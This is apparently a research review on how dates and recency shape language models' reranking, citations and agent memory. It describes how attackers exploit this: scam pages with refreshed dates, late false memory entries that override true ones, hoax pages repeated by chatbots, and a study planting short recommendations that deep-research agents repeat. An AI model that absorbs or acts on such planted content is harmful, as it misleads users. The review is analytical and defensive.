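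None of these studies measured that effect directly. Zhao and Zhu isolated the effect of order, but mainly with invented biographies and models of at most 682 million parameters. Öncel and colleagues used real web text but didn't compare different orders. Neither team planted false claims. A direct test would put a true claim and a false one in different months of web text, then swap the months. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark that gives a model 114 monthly web crawls one at a time, would suit this test. Researchers could compare the result with a vote among models trained on separate months.

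## Do language models prefer passages with newer dates?

The effect of dates is much easier to test with retrieved passages than with training data. A researcher can change a passage's date, leave the rest of the text alone and see whether the model treats the passage differently.

### A hundred invented dates

Fang and colleagues, at Waseda University in Tokyo, ran this kind of test on seven models acting as rerankers, including GPT-4o and small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They used 53 queries from one public test collection and 76 from another. For each query:

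1. A keyword search supplied 100 passages.
2. The model put them in order of relevance, reading ten at a time.
3. The researchers added an invented publication date to the start of each passage. The lowest-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, the one above it got 1 January 2024, and so on up to the top passage, which got 1 January 1926.
4. The model ranked the passages again.

The average year of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) to 4.8 years (Llama 3 8B). The largest move by a single passage was 95 places.

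In a second experiment, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. All four models changed some of their choices, from an average of 8.9% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B to 25.2% for Llama 3 8B. Larger models generally changed their choices less often, but the model family mattered too. Qwen2.5-7B changed its choice for 12.1% of pairs, while Llama 3 70B, which is ten times its size, did so for 21.0%.

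### How much of this is reshuffling?

In the ranking experiment, each passage was dated one year later than the one above it in the first ranking, so a shift of one year is the same as a shift of one place. The top ten therefore began with the ten oldest dates, and any change in which passages made the top ten would make its average date later. If one passage climbed from 58th place and pushed out the tenth, the average would rise by 4.8 years. A random shuffle would raise it by 45 years on average, and sorting the whole list from newest to oldest would raise it by 90.

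Fang and colleagues tested whether the shift was greater than zero, but reshuffling from any cause would produce such a shift. The models could also have reshuffled the passages because the second ranking started from the first one's order, which meant they compared different groups of passages, and because every passage had some extra text. The researchers also found that the lower part of the list became older, but random mixing would do that too, because it pulls the average date of every part of the list towards the middle.

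The experiment with pairs has a similar weakness. The passage the model chose first always got the old date, so every switch counted as a preference for the newer date. A model may have only a slight preference between two equally good passages, in which case any added text could change its choice.

Fang and colleagues didn't try putting the same date on every passage, which would have shown how much reshuffling happens even when the dates don't differ. Assigning the dates at random would also have helped, because the average year of the top ten would then be as likely to fall as to rise if the model had no preference between dates.

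The dates were odd, too, because 65 of every 100 passages got a date before 1991, when the web opened to the public, even though the passages came from web pages. A model could reasonably rank a web page lower if it was dated 1926. The models were also released in 2023 and 2024, so their training data included little or no text from 2025. The results are some evidence that dates affect rankings, but they don't show how a current model would choose between a page from last month and one from this morning.

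### Swapping the labels

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, avoided the reshuffling problem by trying the labels both ways round. They asked six models to pick the better of two texts, once with the first labelled as coming from 2025 and the second from 1950, and once with the labels swapped. They measured

shift = share choosing the first text when it has the new label − share choosing it when it has the old label.

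Random changes in a model's choice should cancel out here, since they are as likely to favour the old label as the new one. On pieces of creative writing, the shift ranged from 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. A story isn't better for being recent, so this shift is a bias.

The shift was larger on explanations of factual subjects than on creative writing. It was 30 points compared with 16 for GPT-4o, and 37 compared with 14 for Llama 3 70B. Some of that difference may be sensible, because an explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. The figures are rough, though, because there were only 100 pairs of each kind.

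The models rarely gave the date as a reason. When judging explanations, four of the six never mentioned it. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned it 46% and 57% of the time, but they still favoured the new label by 37 and 32 points. Asking a model to explain its choice is therefore a poor way to find out whether a date influenced it.

### When is the preference useful?

Researchers can test whether a model's preference for newer passages is useful or a bias by swapping the passages' dates, both on questions whose answers change and on questions whose answers don't. If the model uses dates well, the swap should shift its preference a lot when the question is who runs Home Depot, where a newer date is a good reason to prefer a passage, and hardly at all when the question is why the sky is blue. If both shifts are large, the model is reacting to dates whether or not they matter.

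*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between questions whose answers have changed and questions whose answers have not. The researchers wrote the first kind about 3,658 facts, such as who coaches a football team. For each one, a reranker had to find the passage with the current answer among 50 others, many of them from outdated versions of Wikipedia. The unchanging questions came from an existing collection, and the researchers put random dates on the passages for these questions, so the dates carried no information.

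They then tried several ways of making one reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, take dates into account. One was TempRALM, an earlier method that adds a score for a passage's date to its score for relevance. They also had a model repeatedly rewrite the reranker's instructions after reading its mistakes, and kept the versions that worked best. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 if the right passages always come first.

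| Method | Changing answers | Unchanging answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Instructions best for changing answers | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Instructions best for unchanging answers | 68.9 | 62.3 |

Adding a date score to every passage raised performance by 15 points where dates mattered and lowered it by 21 where they didn't. The best instructions raised it by 17 and lowered it by less than 2, so the reranker could largely determine from the question whether to use the dates. However, the dates on the changing facts were accurate, and a reranker that has learned to follow dates more closely would probably follow false ones more closely too.

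An and colleagues also report that existing rerankers have a strong bias towards older passages, which seems to contradict the other experiments. Among the wrong passages that 19 rerankers placed above the right one, between 84% and 98% were outdated. But if 90% of the wrong passages in the list were outdated, a reranker that ignored dates would also produce a figure of about 90%. The result is good evidence that rerankers often fail to use dates when they should, but weaker evidence that they prefer old text.

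### Matching the date in the question

A date can also mislead a model without looking especially new. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) studied the date on which a tool fetched a page, which some web tools return with the text. The fetch date isn't evidence of when the page was written, because a tool can fetch a two-year-old version today.

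One of their questions was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The model received two versions of a Wikipedia page, both with accurate revision times. The older version named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one named the Boston Bruins. The researchers then labelled one version as collected on 16 July and the other on 17 July, and swapped the labels.

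Across 595 such pages, five open-weight models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the date in the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%.

The models seem to have been drawn to the date that matched the question. This isn't a preference for newer dates, because the version that misled them had the earlier collection date. When the researchers used 15 July instead of 17 July, so that the matching date was the later one, accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points. Swapping two dates that were both months after the one in the question made little difference.

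When a question is about the present, today's date is the one that best matches the question and also the newest a page can honestly have. Some of what looks like a preference for newer pages may therefore be a preference for pages whose dates match the question. An attacker doesn't need to know which preference a model has, because putting today's date on a page exploits both.

### Newer models and possible remedies

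Oh and colleagues repeated the swap with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 128 Wikipedia pages. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. That is a much smaller loss than the open-weight models had, but the cause is unclear because both models always do some reasoning before they answer, so the test can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of their other differences. Turning reasoning on reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8 points even with reasoning.

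Telling the open-weight models not to choose by collection date hardly helped, and they still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points. It may be better to keep a misleading date out of the prompt, or to have ordinary software pick the right version before the model reads anything. For questions about the earlier date, selecting the latest version that existed by then raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points over giving the model both versions without collection dates. But this requires knowing that the two texts are versions of the same page, and the latest version may have been vandalized.

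Telling a model when a document applies works better than giving it only a date. Ahmed and colleagues gave models an old recommendation and changed only the date of the question, which made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47.

They also tried reranking the documents by date before giving them to the model. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the list. Neither remedy protects much against planted content if the attacker supplies the dates.

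### How old are the pages that AI services cite?

Commercial AI services cite newer pages than ordinary search returns, at least for shopping questions. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars to three AI services and to Google Search. They collected up to ten links per question and looked for a date in each page's code or text. "Dated" in the table is the share of links for which they found a date.

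| Service | Electronics: median age | Dated | Cars: median age | Dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google Search | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

More than half of Google's results about cars had no usable date, so the true median could be quite different from 493 days. The services also use different kinds of sources. In a separate set of electronics questions, 34% of Google's results were from social media and forums, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. If forum threads tend to be older than reviews, that could explain part of the gap.

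Companies that sell advice on appearing in AI answers have published larger counts, but much of their data is missing. *URL Freshness in LLM-Generated Answers* (Bhan, 2025), from the marketing firm Search Atlas, reports that most pages cited by OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity were less than about 300 days old. But Bhan found dates for only 10,329 of 90,000 citations and did not compare the results with ordinary search. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026), from the firm Discovered Labs, gives median ages for cited pages from 5.1 months for Claude to 8.0 months for ChatGPT. These figures come from about 101,000 dated citations out of some two million, all from questions about business software.

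The age of cited pages also depends on the kind of question. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, a study from a Beijing company's research institute, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to the ages of pages cited by four Chinese services. The number of citations halved with every 39 days of page age for time-sensitive questions and every 68 days for other questions. A sensible system would likewise favour newer pages more strongly for time-sensitive questions, though these figures also leave out pages without dates.

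### Why recent citations don't reveal a preference

A model can cite mostly recent pages without preferring them. For example, most pages that compare this year's phones are from this year, so even a model that chose relevant pages at random would cite mostly recent ones. To detect a preference, researchers need to know the ages of the pages that the model could have cited but didn't.

The search step narrows the choice further. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about home internet to the model behind their ChatGPT data and recorded its searches. Every page the model cited came from its search tool, and on average it consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It also added the current year to 23% of its search queries, compared with 2% for Gemini's model. A search for "best fibre internet 2026" will return recent pages however the model then uses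 them. Adding the year is a kind of preference for newer pages, but the model applies it before it has seen any page's date.

The order of search results can also lead a model to cite newer pages. In an experiment with fixed sources, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. If the search tool puts newer pages near the top, a model that tends to cite what it reads first will cite newer pages, even if it ignores their dates.

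Comparing pages on the same website better isolates the effect of age, which looks small. Chen and Koudas found that pages one standard deviation older received 5.1% fewer citations, but the result failed one of their five checks. Moore and Dunne found that older pages received about 3.5% more citations. Older pages may have had more time to collect citations during the study.

All these ages also depend on claimed dates, so a review from 2022 with a refreshed date may count as a week old in a citation study. Fang and colleagues, citing earlier studies of the web, say that most page updates are minor. Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by preferring publication dates to modification dates, but a publisher can change both.

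It isn't clear that refreshing a page's date gets it cited more often. The effects within websites are too small and inconsistent to support that claim, and the model may not receive a date that appears only in a page's code. A direct test would take the pages a search returned, keep their text and order fixed, swap the dates given to the model, and count how often its citations change.

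## How fast should old information lose weight in retrieval and memory?

Apart from any preference for new dates that a model already has, developers can build one into the search step by scoring documents lower as they age. They usually choose a half-life, the time in which the weight given to a document's newness falls by half. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested a typical formula:

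score = α · cosine similarity + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age / h)

Cosine similarity measures how closely a document's meaning matches the question's, with 1 for a perfect match. α sets how much that match counts compared with newness, and h is the half-life. The defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days.

Take a page that is 28 days old and has a similarity of 0.90. Two half-lives have passed, so it gets a quarter of the full score for newness:

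0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.705

A page dated today gets the full 0.3, so it can outrank the older page with a similarity of only 0.58. If the older page were several years old and just as relevant, a similarity of 0.48 would be enough.

### What the formula fixed

Grofsky tested the formula on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities with five searches, including one for the latest SQL injection flaws. Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant record in the top ten. The formula did so in two of the five searches with the default settings and in three with α = 0.3. But the share of relevant records in the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default settings and 68% with α = 0.3.

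Scoring for newness did not bring a record near the top of the results when its wording matched the query poorly. The newest record on privilege escalation ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and even with α = 0.3 it rose only to 104th. Many search systems would never have scored it for newness, because they rerank only a short list of the most similar documents. The newest relevant record was among the 50 most similar in only one of the five searches.

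With the default settings, the newest event never reached the top ten in two searches of a log of 849,579 computer logons and logoffs. With α = 0.3 and a half-life of three days, it reached the top ten in both. The defaults probably failed because the log grows so quickly. Under them, being a day older lowers an event's score by only 0.014 points, which a slight difference in wording can outweigh. The new settings increase this to 0.14 points. But Grofsky chose them using the same two searches, so they may not suit others.

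Under this formula, planted content can outrank more relevant pages by being newer. A scam page dated this morning gets the full score for newness, while an airline's real contact page may get almost none because nobody has needed to change it for years. The scammer can renew the date every day and copy the wording of likely questions to raise the similarity. A developer can limit the damage by raising α, since newness can make up for a similarity gap of at most (1 − α)/α, which is 0.43 at the default and 0.11 at α = 0.9.

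Another weakness is that Grofsky measures age from the newest date in the collection rather than from today, so that repeated tests give the same results. A live system shouldn't copy this, because one page dated a year ahead would make every other page count as at least a year old and wipe out their scores for newness.

### Different facts, different rates

*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a document's relevance by exp(−βt), where t is the document's age and β is the decay rate. The half-life is about 0.69/β, and documents lose no weight with age when β = 0. The best rate ranged from 0 for diagnoses in hospital records to 10 for political events in the ICEWS14 dataset.

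That range probably exaggerates how much the facts themselves differ. The best rates for GDELT, another dataset of political events, were 0.3 to 0.6, so some of the gap must come from the datasets, perhaps including how they measure time. Comparisons within one dataset are safer. In the hospital records, the best rate was 0.05 for laboratory results and 0.001 for vital signs, which is 50 times slower. Even this difference is odd, since blood pressure can change within hours. The best rate is the one that helps most in a particular retrieval test, and it may not match how quickly a fact goes out of date.

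Simply favouring recent material made results worse. On GDELT, Syed and colleagues measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The score was 0.197 when they ignored age, 0.105 when they ranked by recency alone and 0.293 when they used a fitted decay rate. On 897 questions about the news, favouring recent articles cut accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%.

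For the news questions, favoring documents from near the date a question asked about worked better than favoring recent ones, as Dakka and colleagues had found with news archives. Accuracy rose to 48.8% when the researchers supplied the right date. When software had to extract the date from the question, accuracy was 45.9%, barely higher than when age was ignored, because the software found a date in only 37.8% of the questions.

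Syed and colleagues also derive an ideal decay rate for quantities that fluctuate around a normal level, such as potassium in the blood. If a deviation from normal shrinks in proportion to exp(−κt), so does the correlation between an old reading and today's level. The share of today's variation that the old reading can predict is the square of that correlation, exp(−2κt), so the ideal decay rate is β = 2κ. For example, if deviations halve every ten days, a reading loses half its predictive value every five days.

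A telephone number, by contrast, stays fully accurate until the company replaces it, so its weight should depend on how likely the company is to have already done so.

### How long facts last

Survival analysis is a way of estimating how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient dying or a machine breaking down, that also makes use of the cases where it hasn't happened yet. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, applies it to facts, with the arrival of a clearly different value as the event. The chance that a fact is still current at age t is

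S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k),

where τ is the typical lifetime and k describes how the risk of replacement changes with age. If k = 1 the risk is constant, which gives an ordinary half-life. If k is below 1, the risk falls the longer a fact has lasted.

Karhade tracked text from 107 Wikipedia articles through their revisions:

| Kind of text | Median lifetime observed | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 7,358 days | 0% |
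| Fields in the box of key facts | 3,650 days | 37% |
| Section summaries | 93 days | 65% |
| Opening sentences | 43 days | 92% |

These figures reflect editing as well as changes in the world, because a thoroughly reworded opening sentence counts as replaced even if its facts stay the same.

In all six groups of Wikipedia text to which Karhade fitted the curve, k was below 1, as it was in nine of ten groups of simulated medical records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which patients take in courses of fixed length. For opening sentences, k was 0.353 and τ was 181 days, so a new opening sentence has a 72% chance of being replaced within a year, while one that has lasted five years has a 14% chance of being replaced in the next year. A fixed half-life would give both the same chance.

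Individual facts may not become more reliable with age. The fragile ones may just disappear early, leaving the durable ones. Either way, a claim's survival is evidence of its truth only if somebody would have corrected a mistake. For example, a false telephone number on a neglected page can last as long as a real one.

Karhade then compared decay rules on invented data, using a standard measure of the top five results. Ignoring age scored 0.274, while a single decay rate scored only 0.015 because it ranked permanent facts too low for being old. Fitting a rate to each kind of fact brought the score back to 0.260. By another measure, the share of relevant facts in the top ten, one version of the fitted rates did slightly better than ignoring age, 26.6% against 24.8%. So fitting the rates mostly repaired the damage that a single rate had caused. *EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses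 a cruder protection. It sets a minimum so that age alone can't reduce a useful memory's importance to zero.

In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) fitted half-lives to the web pages that search returns for different kinds of questions. The half-lives were 3 hours for live scores and prices, 15 hours for financial and other news, 16 days for company facts and policies, and 22 days for "timeless" facts. They assumed a half-life of 30 seconds for traffic and weather.

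National capitals don't change every three weeks. Mansoor and colleagues counted any change to a page's main text, but when a language model checked a sample, only 34.3% of the changes affected the answer. If that share held for timeless facts, their half-life would be about 64 days, which is still far too short.

The mistake does less harm in their system because the system uses age to decide when to search again. It reuses a saved answer until the estimated chance that the answer is out of date exceeds 10%, which takes about two days for timeless facts and 18 minutes for live scores. If the half-life is too short, the system runs an unnecessary search but doesn't rank a correct page lower. The new search can still return a planted page.

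### The cost of ignoring age

Outdated documents can do a lot of damage, so using no decay is risky, just as using a bad decay rate is. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia in 2024. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and declining to answer scored 0. Each model received one current passage and two irrelevant ones, and then the same three plus one outdated passage. The table gives points per 100 questions.

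| Model | Without the outdated passage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 33.8 |

This happened even though the prompt gave the current date and each document's date, and told the model to prefer the latest information. Retrieving outdated passages was also worse than retrieving nothing useful, because models often gave a confident wrong answer when they would otherwise have declined to answer.

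Sorting the passages by date didn't reliably help. The largest model scored 78.6 with the newest first and 54.4 with the oldest first, but Qwen scored 4.9 with the newest first and 48.3 with the oldest first. These are all 2024 models, and current ones may do better.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding decay to the search engine. The share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. Their test is harder than most real searches, since the old and new versions of an article are nearly identical. Still, it shows the problem with decay, which lowers the ranking of every old document, even if nothing has replaced it.

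### When the newest entry replaces the old one

An agent's memory can be more precise, because it can record which fact replaced which. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a system that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". If a new entry has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system retires the old entry and keeps it only as history. A fact therefore keeps its full weight until another replaces it, and nobody has to choose a half-life.

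The system requires exact matches on subject and relation because similarity scores don't distinguish an update from a repetition. In Yadav's sample, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original statement and restatements had 0.80. Changing 8000 to 8080 alters less of the text than rewording the whole sentence does.

Yadav tested the rule on four sets of software facts, such as renamed functions and new version numbers. When a model had to answer, it gave the outdated value 15–40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0–3% of the time with the rule. However, the newest value was always correct in these tests, so trusting it never led to a wrong answer.

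The rule is harder to apply to ordinary conversation. *Knowing the Store* (2026) tested Graphiti, a memory system that records when each fact was valid, and found that it recovered only two of ten replaced facts, or six with looser matching. Graphiti had split each user into three entries, so it often stored a new fact about someone under a different entry from the old one. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an earlier test of updated facts on which two deployed systems, Mem0 and Zep, scored just 18 and 7.

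Other systems make an entry harder to replace. In *MEMOIR* (2026), a new entry replaces an old one only if the two are very similar, a contradiction detector flags them, and a model judges that the new entry supersedes the old in response to at least two of three differently worded prompts. The system can also undo the replacement later. These checks should prevent many accidental replacements, but a well-written false update could pass all of them because they test only whether two statements conflict and which came later.

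### Old facts that come back

The newest entry in a memory isn't always the newest fact. Suppose an agent records that Richard McPhail runs Home Depot and then opens an older article, from October, that names Ted Decker. If the agent always trusts its newest entry, it will replace McPhail with Decker.

Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested this with 130 changes taken from software fixes. Yadav gave the memory system all the old values and then all the new ones, and it answered 98.5% of questions correctly. After the old statements were repeated once, accuracy fell to 10.8%. Adding a guard that never restores a retired value brought accuracy back to 97.7%. The test repeated every old fact, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use.

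The guard fails if the old value really returns, for example when a developer undoes a change. Yadav proves that no fixed rule that uses only the values and their order can handle both cases. Call the old value A and the new one B. The agent sees A, B, A both when it rereads an old file, where the right answer is B, and when a developer restores the old setting, where the right answer is A. Such a rule gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of them wrong.

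The entries don't show whether the last one records a change or only another reading. Sorting them by when their sources were written would deal with the October article, but only if its date is genuine. Yadav notes that a page's claim to be a correction can't settle the question either.

The guard could also protect a planted claim. Suppose an agent's memory holds an airline's real telephone number, and a number from a scam page replaces it. When the agent next visits the airline's own website and reads the real number, the guard treats that number as retired and blocks the correction the agent would otherwise have made.

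Showing a model an old value alongside the current one can cause errors, even when the two are correctly labeled. When Yadav gave a model the history of each value ("was A; is now B") instead of just the current value, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 84.6%. Leaving old values out is safer unless the question is about the past.

### False entries that arrive late

If a memory system always uses the newest entry, an attacker only has to write last. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, simulated attacks on a memory that already held four true entries from trusted sources. Under that rule, one later false entry always overrode them. A rule that used the most common value withstood three false entries but not ten.

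Singh's alternative gives each entry a reliability r and updates the memory by Bayes' rule. The entry's source sets an upper limit on r, however confident the wording is. The limit is needed because software that judged reliability by wording alone gave confidently phrased falsehoods an average of 0.96. If there are two possible values, each entry multiplies the odds of the value it supports by

r / (1 − r).

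For web content the limit was 0.2, so each false entry divided the odds of the false value by four, and the attack never worked, even with 50 entries.

A true report from a source with a limit below 0.5 also counts as evidence against its own claim. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with a limit of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Setting r to 0.5 would give such an entry no weight, which seems more reasonable for a source that is merely unknown.

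The defence also depends on knowing where the text originally came from. If a trusted tool passed on web text and the memory gave it the tool's higher limit, the attack again succeeded every time. All of these results come from a simulation in which Singh assigned the limits correctly in advance. In ordinary conversations without an attacker, newest-wins did about as well as the Bayesian method.

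Lowering confidence in a belief as it ages can also make it easier for false information to overturn. Singh's system has a rule that gradually moves old beliefs towards complete uncertainty, though the tests never triggered it. With two possible values, a belief held at 95% would drop to 72.5% once it had lost half of its original weight. Its odds would fall from 19 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, so a false entry would need much less support to overturn it. This is dangerous if the fact hardly ever changes, though reasonable if it has probably changed by now.

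In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) designed trust scores that fall with age, expecting planted entries to lose influence over time. They found it hard to choose a minimum score, because strict settings could block every entry and loose ones missed subtle attacks. They also found that old entries helped protect an agent that answered questions about patient records. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but only about 7% of the time when it already held a few correct entries, including two about the same patient. Lowering trust in everything old would probably weaken this protection.

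Another approach is to score whoever writes the entries. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), each agent that shares a memory starts with a trust score of 1 and loses the right to write if it falls below 0.3. An entry that contradicts the memory costs 0.02 at first, but the penalty shrinks as the agent's record grows:

penalty = 0.02 / (1 + 0.01n),

where n is the number of good and bad signals so far. A new agent could write about 42 contradictory entries before the system blocked it. One that still had a score of 1 after 500 signals could write about 250, so a patient attacker benefits from behaving well first. The penalty also falls on honest agents, since real news contradicts what the memory holds, and the first agent to report McPhail's appointment would lose trust for it.

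*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection didn't cover attacks on memory.

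## How readily do chatbots repeat newly planted pages?

The simplest way to test whether a chatbot will repeat a planted page is to publish one and ask the chatbot about its subject. Several people did this in 2026, some as journalism and some as a prank, and the chatbots often repeated what the pages said. These results don't show how often chatbots repeat planted pages in general, or whether they repeated these because the pages were new or because no other page answered the question.

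### Hot dogs, rabies and statistics

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site gets little traffic and that the article gave the results of a contest in South Dakota. The contest never took place, but ChatGPT and Google's Gemini presented him as a champion eater. The whole effort took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

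The article was new, but an old one would probably have worked as well. Gizmodo points out that Google's data show almost no search interest in the subject, so the article had no competition.

Newer pages seem to have corrected the error. A reader's comment on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), a post on a security expert's blog, quotes an answer that the chatbot Grok gave by 25 February. It called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and explained that the article was a deliberate fake. This is only one answer, reported by an anonymous reader, but it is plausible because journalists had written about the hoax by then. A preference for the newest pages would have helped here.

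Germain's article resembled the lists in which companies rank themselves first. *Self-promotional listicles still get cited*, by Peec AI, a firm that tracks brands in AI answers, found that such lists accounted for about 11% of AI citations on software between December 2025 and February 2026, but only 3.6% of ChatGPT's.

The next hoax was about two of the most heavily reported people in the world. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum devoted to feeding absurd claims to AI systems, spread a story that Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies after infecting President Trump, who also died. They posted fake obituaries, forged social media posts and dozens of comments treating the deaths as real, according to Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje* (2026). In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI answers reported both deaths, citing WKNA News, a site posing as a local news outlet, and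 a genuine ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies.

Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, adds that Brave's AI search also repeated the story of Vance's death. DuckDuckGo corrected its answer. Brave replied that search engines aren't "oracles of truth" and that users should check the sources.

Newness probably mattered more in this case. An article from May that shows someone alive can't refute a report that the person died in June, so older pages were useless as evidence. Newspapers were still covering Trump every day, but they had no reason to mention rabies, so a search for the story's words would mostly have found pages from the people who invented it. A system could have caught the lie by checking whether Trump had appeared in public that week.

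Metehan Yesilyurt describes a much larger experiment in *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026). A small OpenAI model wrote statistics on 300 topics for each of 200 countries in less than half an hour. Yesilyurt disclosed on the homepage that AI had written everything, but hid the notice from crawlers. Although no other site linked to the new one, OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. During one three-hour period it made over 5,200, while Google's main crawler made 11.

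By October, Google had reportedly stopped showing most of the site, as Yesilyurt had predicted, while ChatGPT kept fetching it. Fetching a page doesn't mean repeating it, however. Growth Memo, a marketing newsletter, reported that as of 8 March GPTBot had made 78,000 requests, but the crawler that opens pages to answer users' questions had made only 642. Search Engine Journal warns that these crawler names are easy to fake, though Yesilyurt counted only requests from addresses that OpenAI publishes as its own.

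Growth Memo concludes that ChatGPT strongly favors fresh content. But GPTBot may just collect any page it hasn't crawled before, in which case it would have crawled 60,000 old pages just as readily.

People also tend to publicise the hoaxes that work, so we can't tell how many failed. None of these experimenters published the same falsehood with an older date, or next to an honest page on the same question, so their results don't show whether chatbots repeated the planted pages because they were new or because no other page answered the question.

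### Thirteen words on a popular page

Researchers at Cornell Tech measured how often AI research agents repeat planted recommendations, without putting anything false online. For *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, they ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open agents, which search the web many times and write a report with citations. For each topic, they found the forum thread, video or similar page that an agent retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up in the search results, their software added about 13 words to the page's summary, recommending a product or business that didn't exist.

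An attack succeeds if the agent receives the planted words and then names the fake product in its report:

P(named) = P(received) × P(named, if received).

| Agent | Received the planted words | Named the product, if received | Named the product, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Overall, the attack worked in 22–37% of runs. The success rate in the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports, is from the middle column. The attack worked nearly as well when the agents read whole Reddit threads with a planted comment of about 130 words at the end of each. In that test, 18–31% of the reports named the product, even though the comments made up at most 4% of what the agents read.

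How often agents repeated the planted claims depended heavily on the subject. Agents that received the planted words named a fake roadside assistance service 45–100% of the time, but a fake cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported real attacks of this kind. The researchers then asked the agent 460 questions about supplements, and it recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

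These rates probably overstate the danger in some ways. The researchers assumed the comment would stay up, but a moderator might delete it, and the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Commercial agents also differ in their exposure. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent.

The planted comments were new but sat on established pages, and the agents had plenty of other sources, so neither newness nor a shortage of pages explains the attack very well. Even when a question has hundreds of good sources, a particular claim about it may have only one. One report recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin alongside several real ones, and nothing contradicted the claim because no other page mentioned the invented restaurant.

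ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a similar result from the marketing agency Fractl, in which models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. Asking the same question twice changed about half of the recommended brands, so one bad answer is weak evidence of what the next user will see.

### Fake shops and wrong numbers

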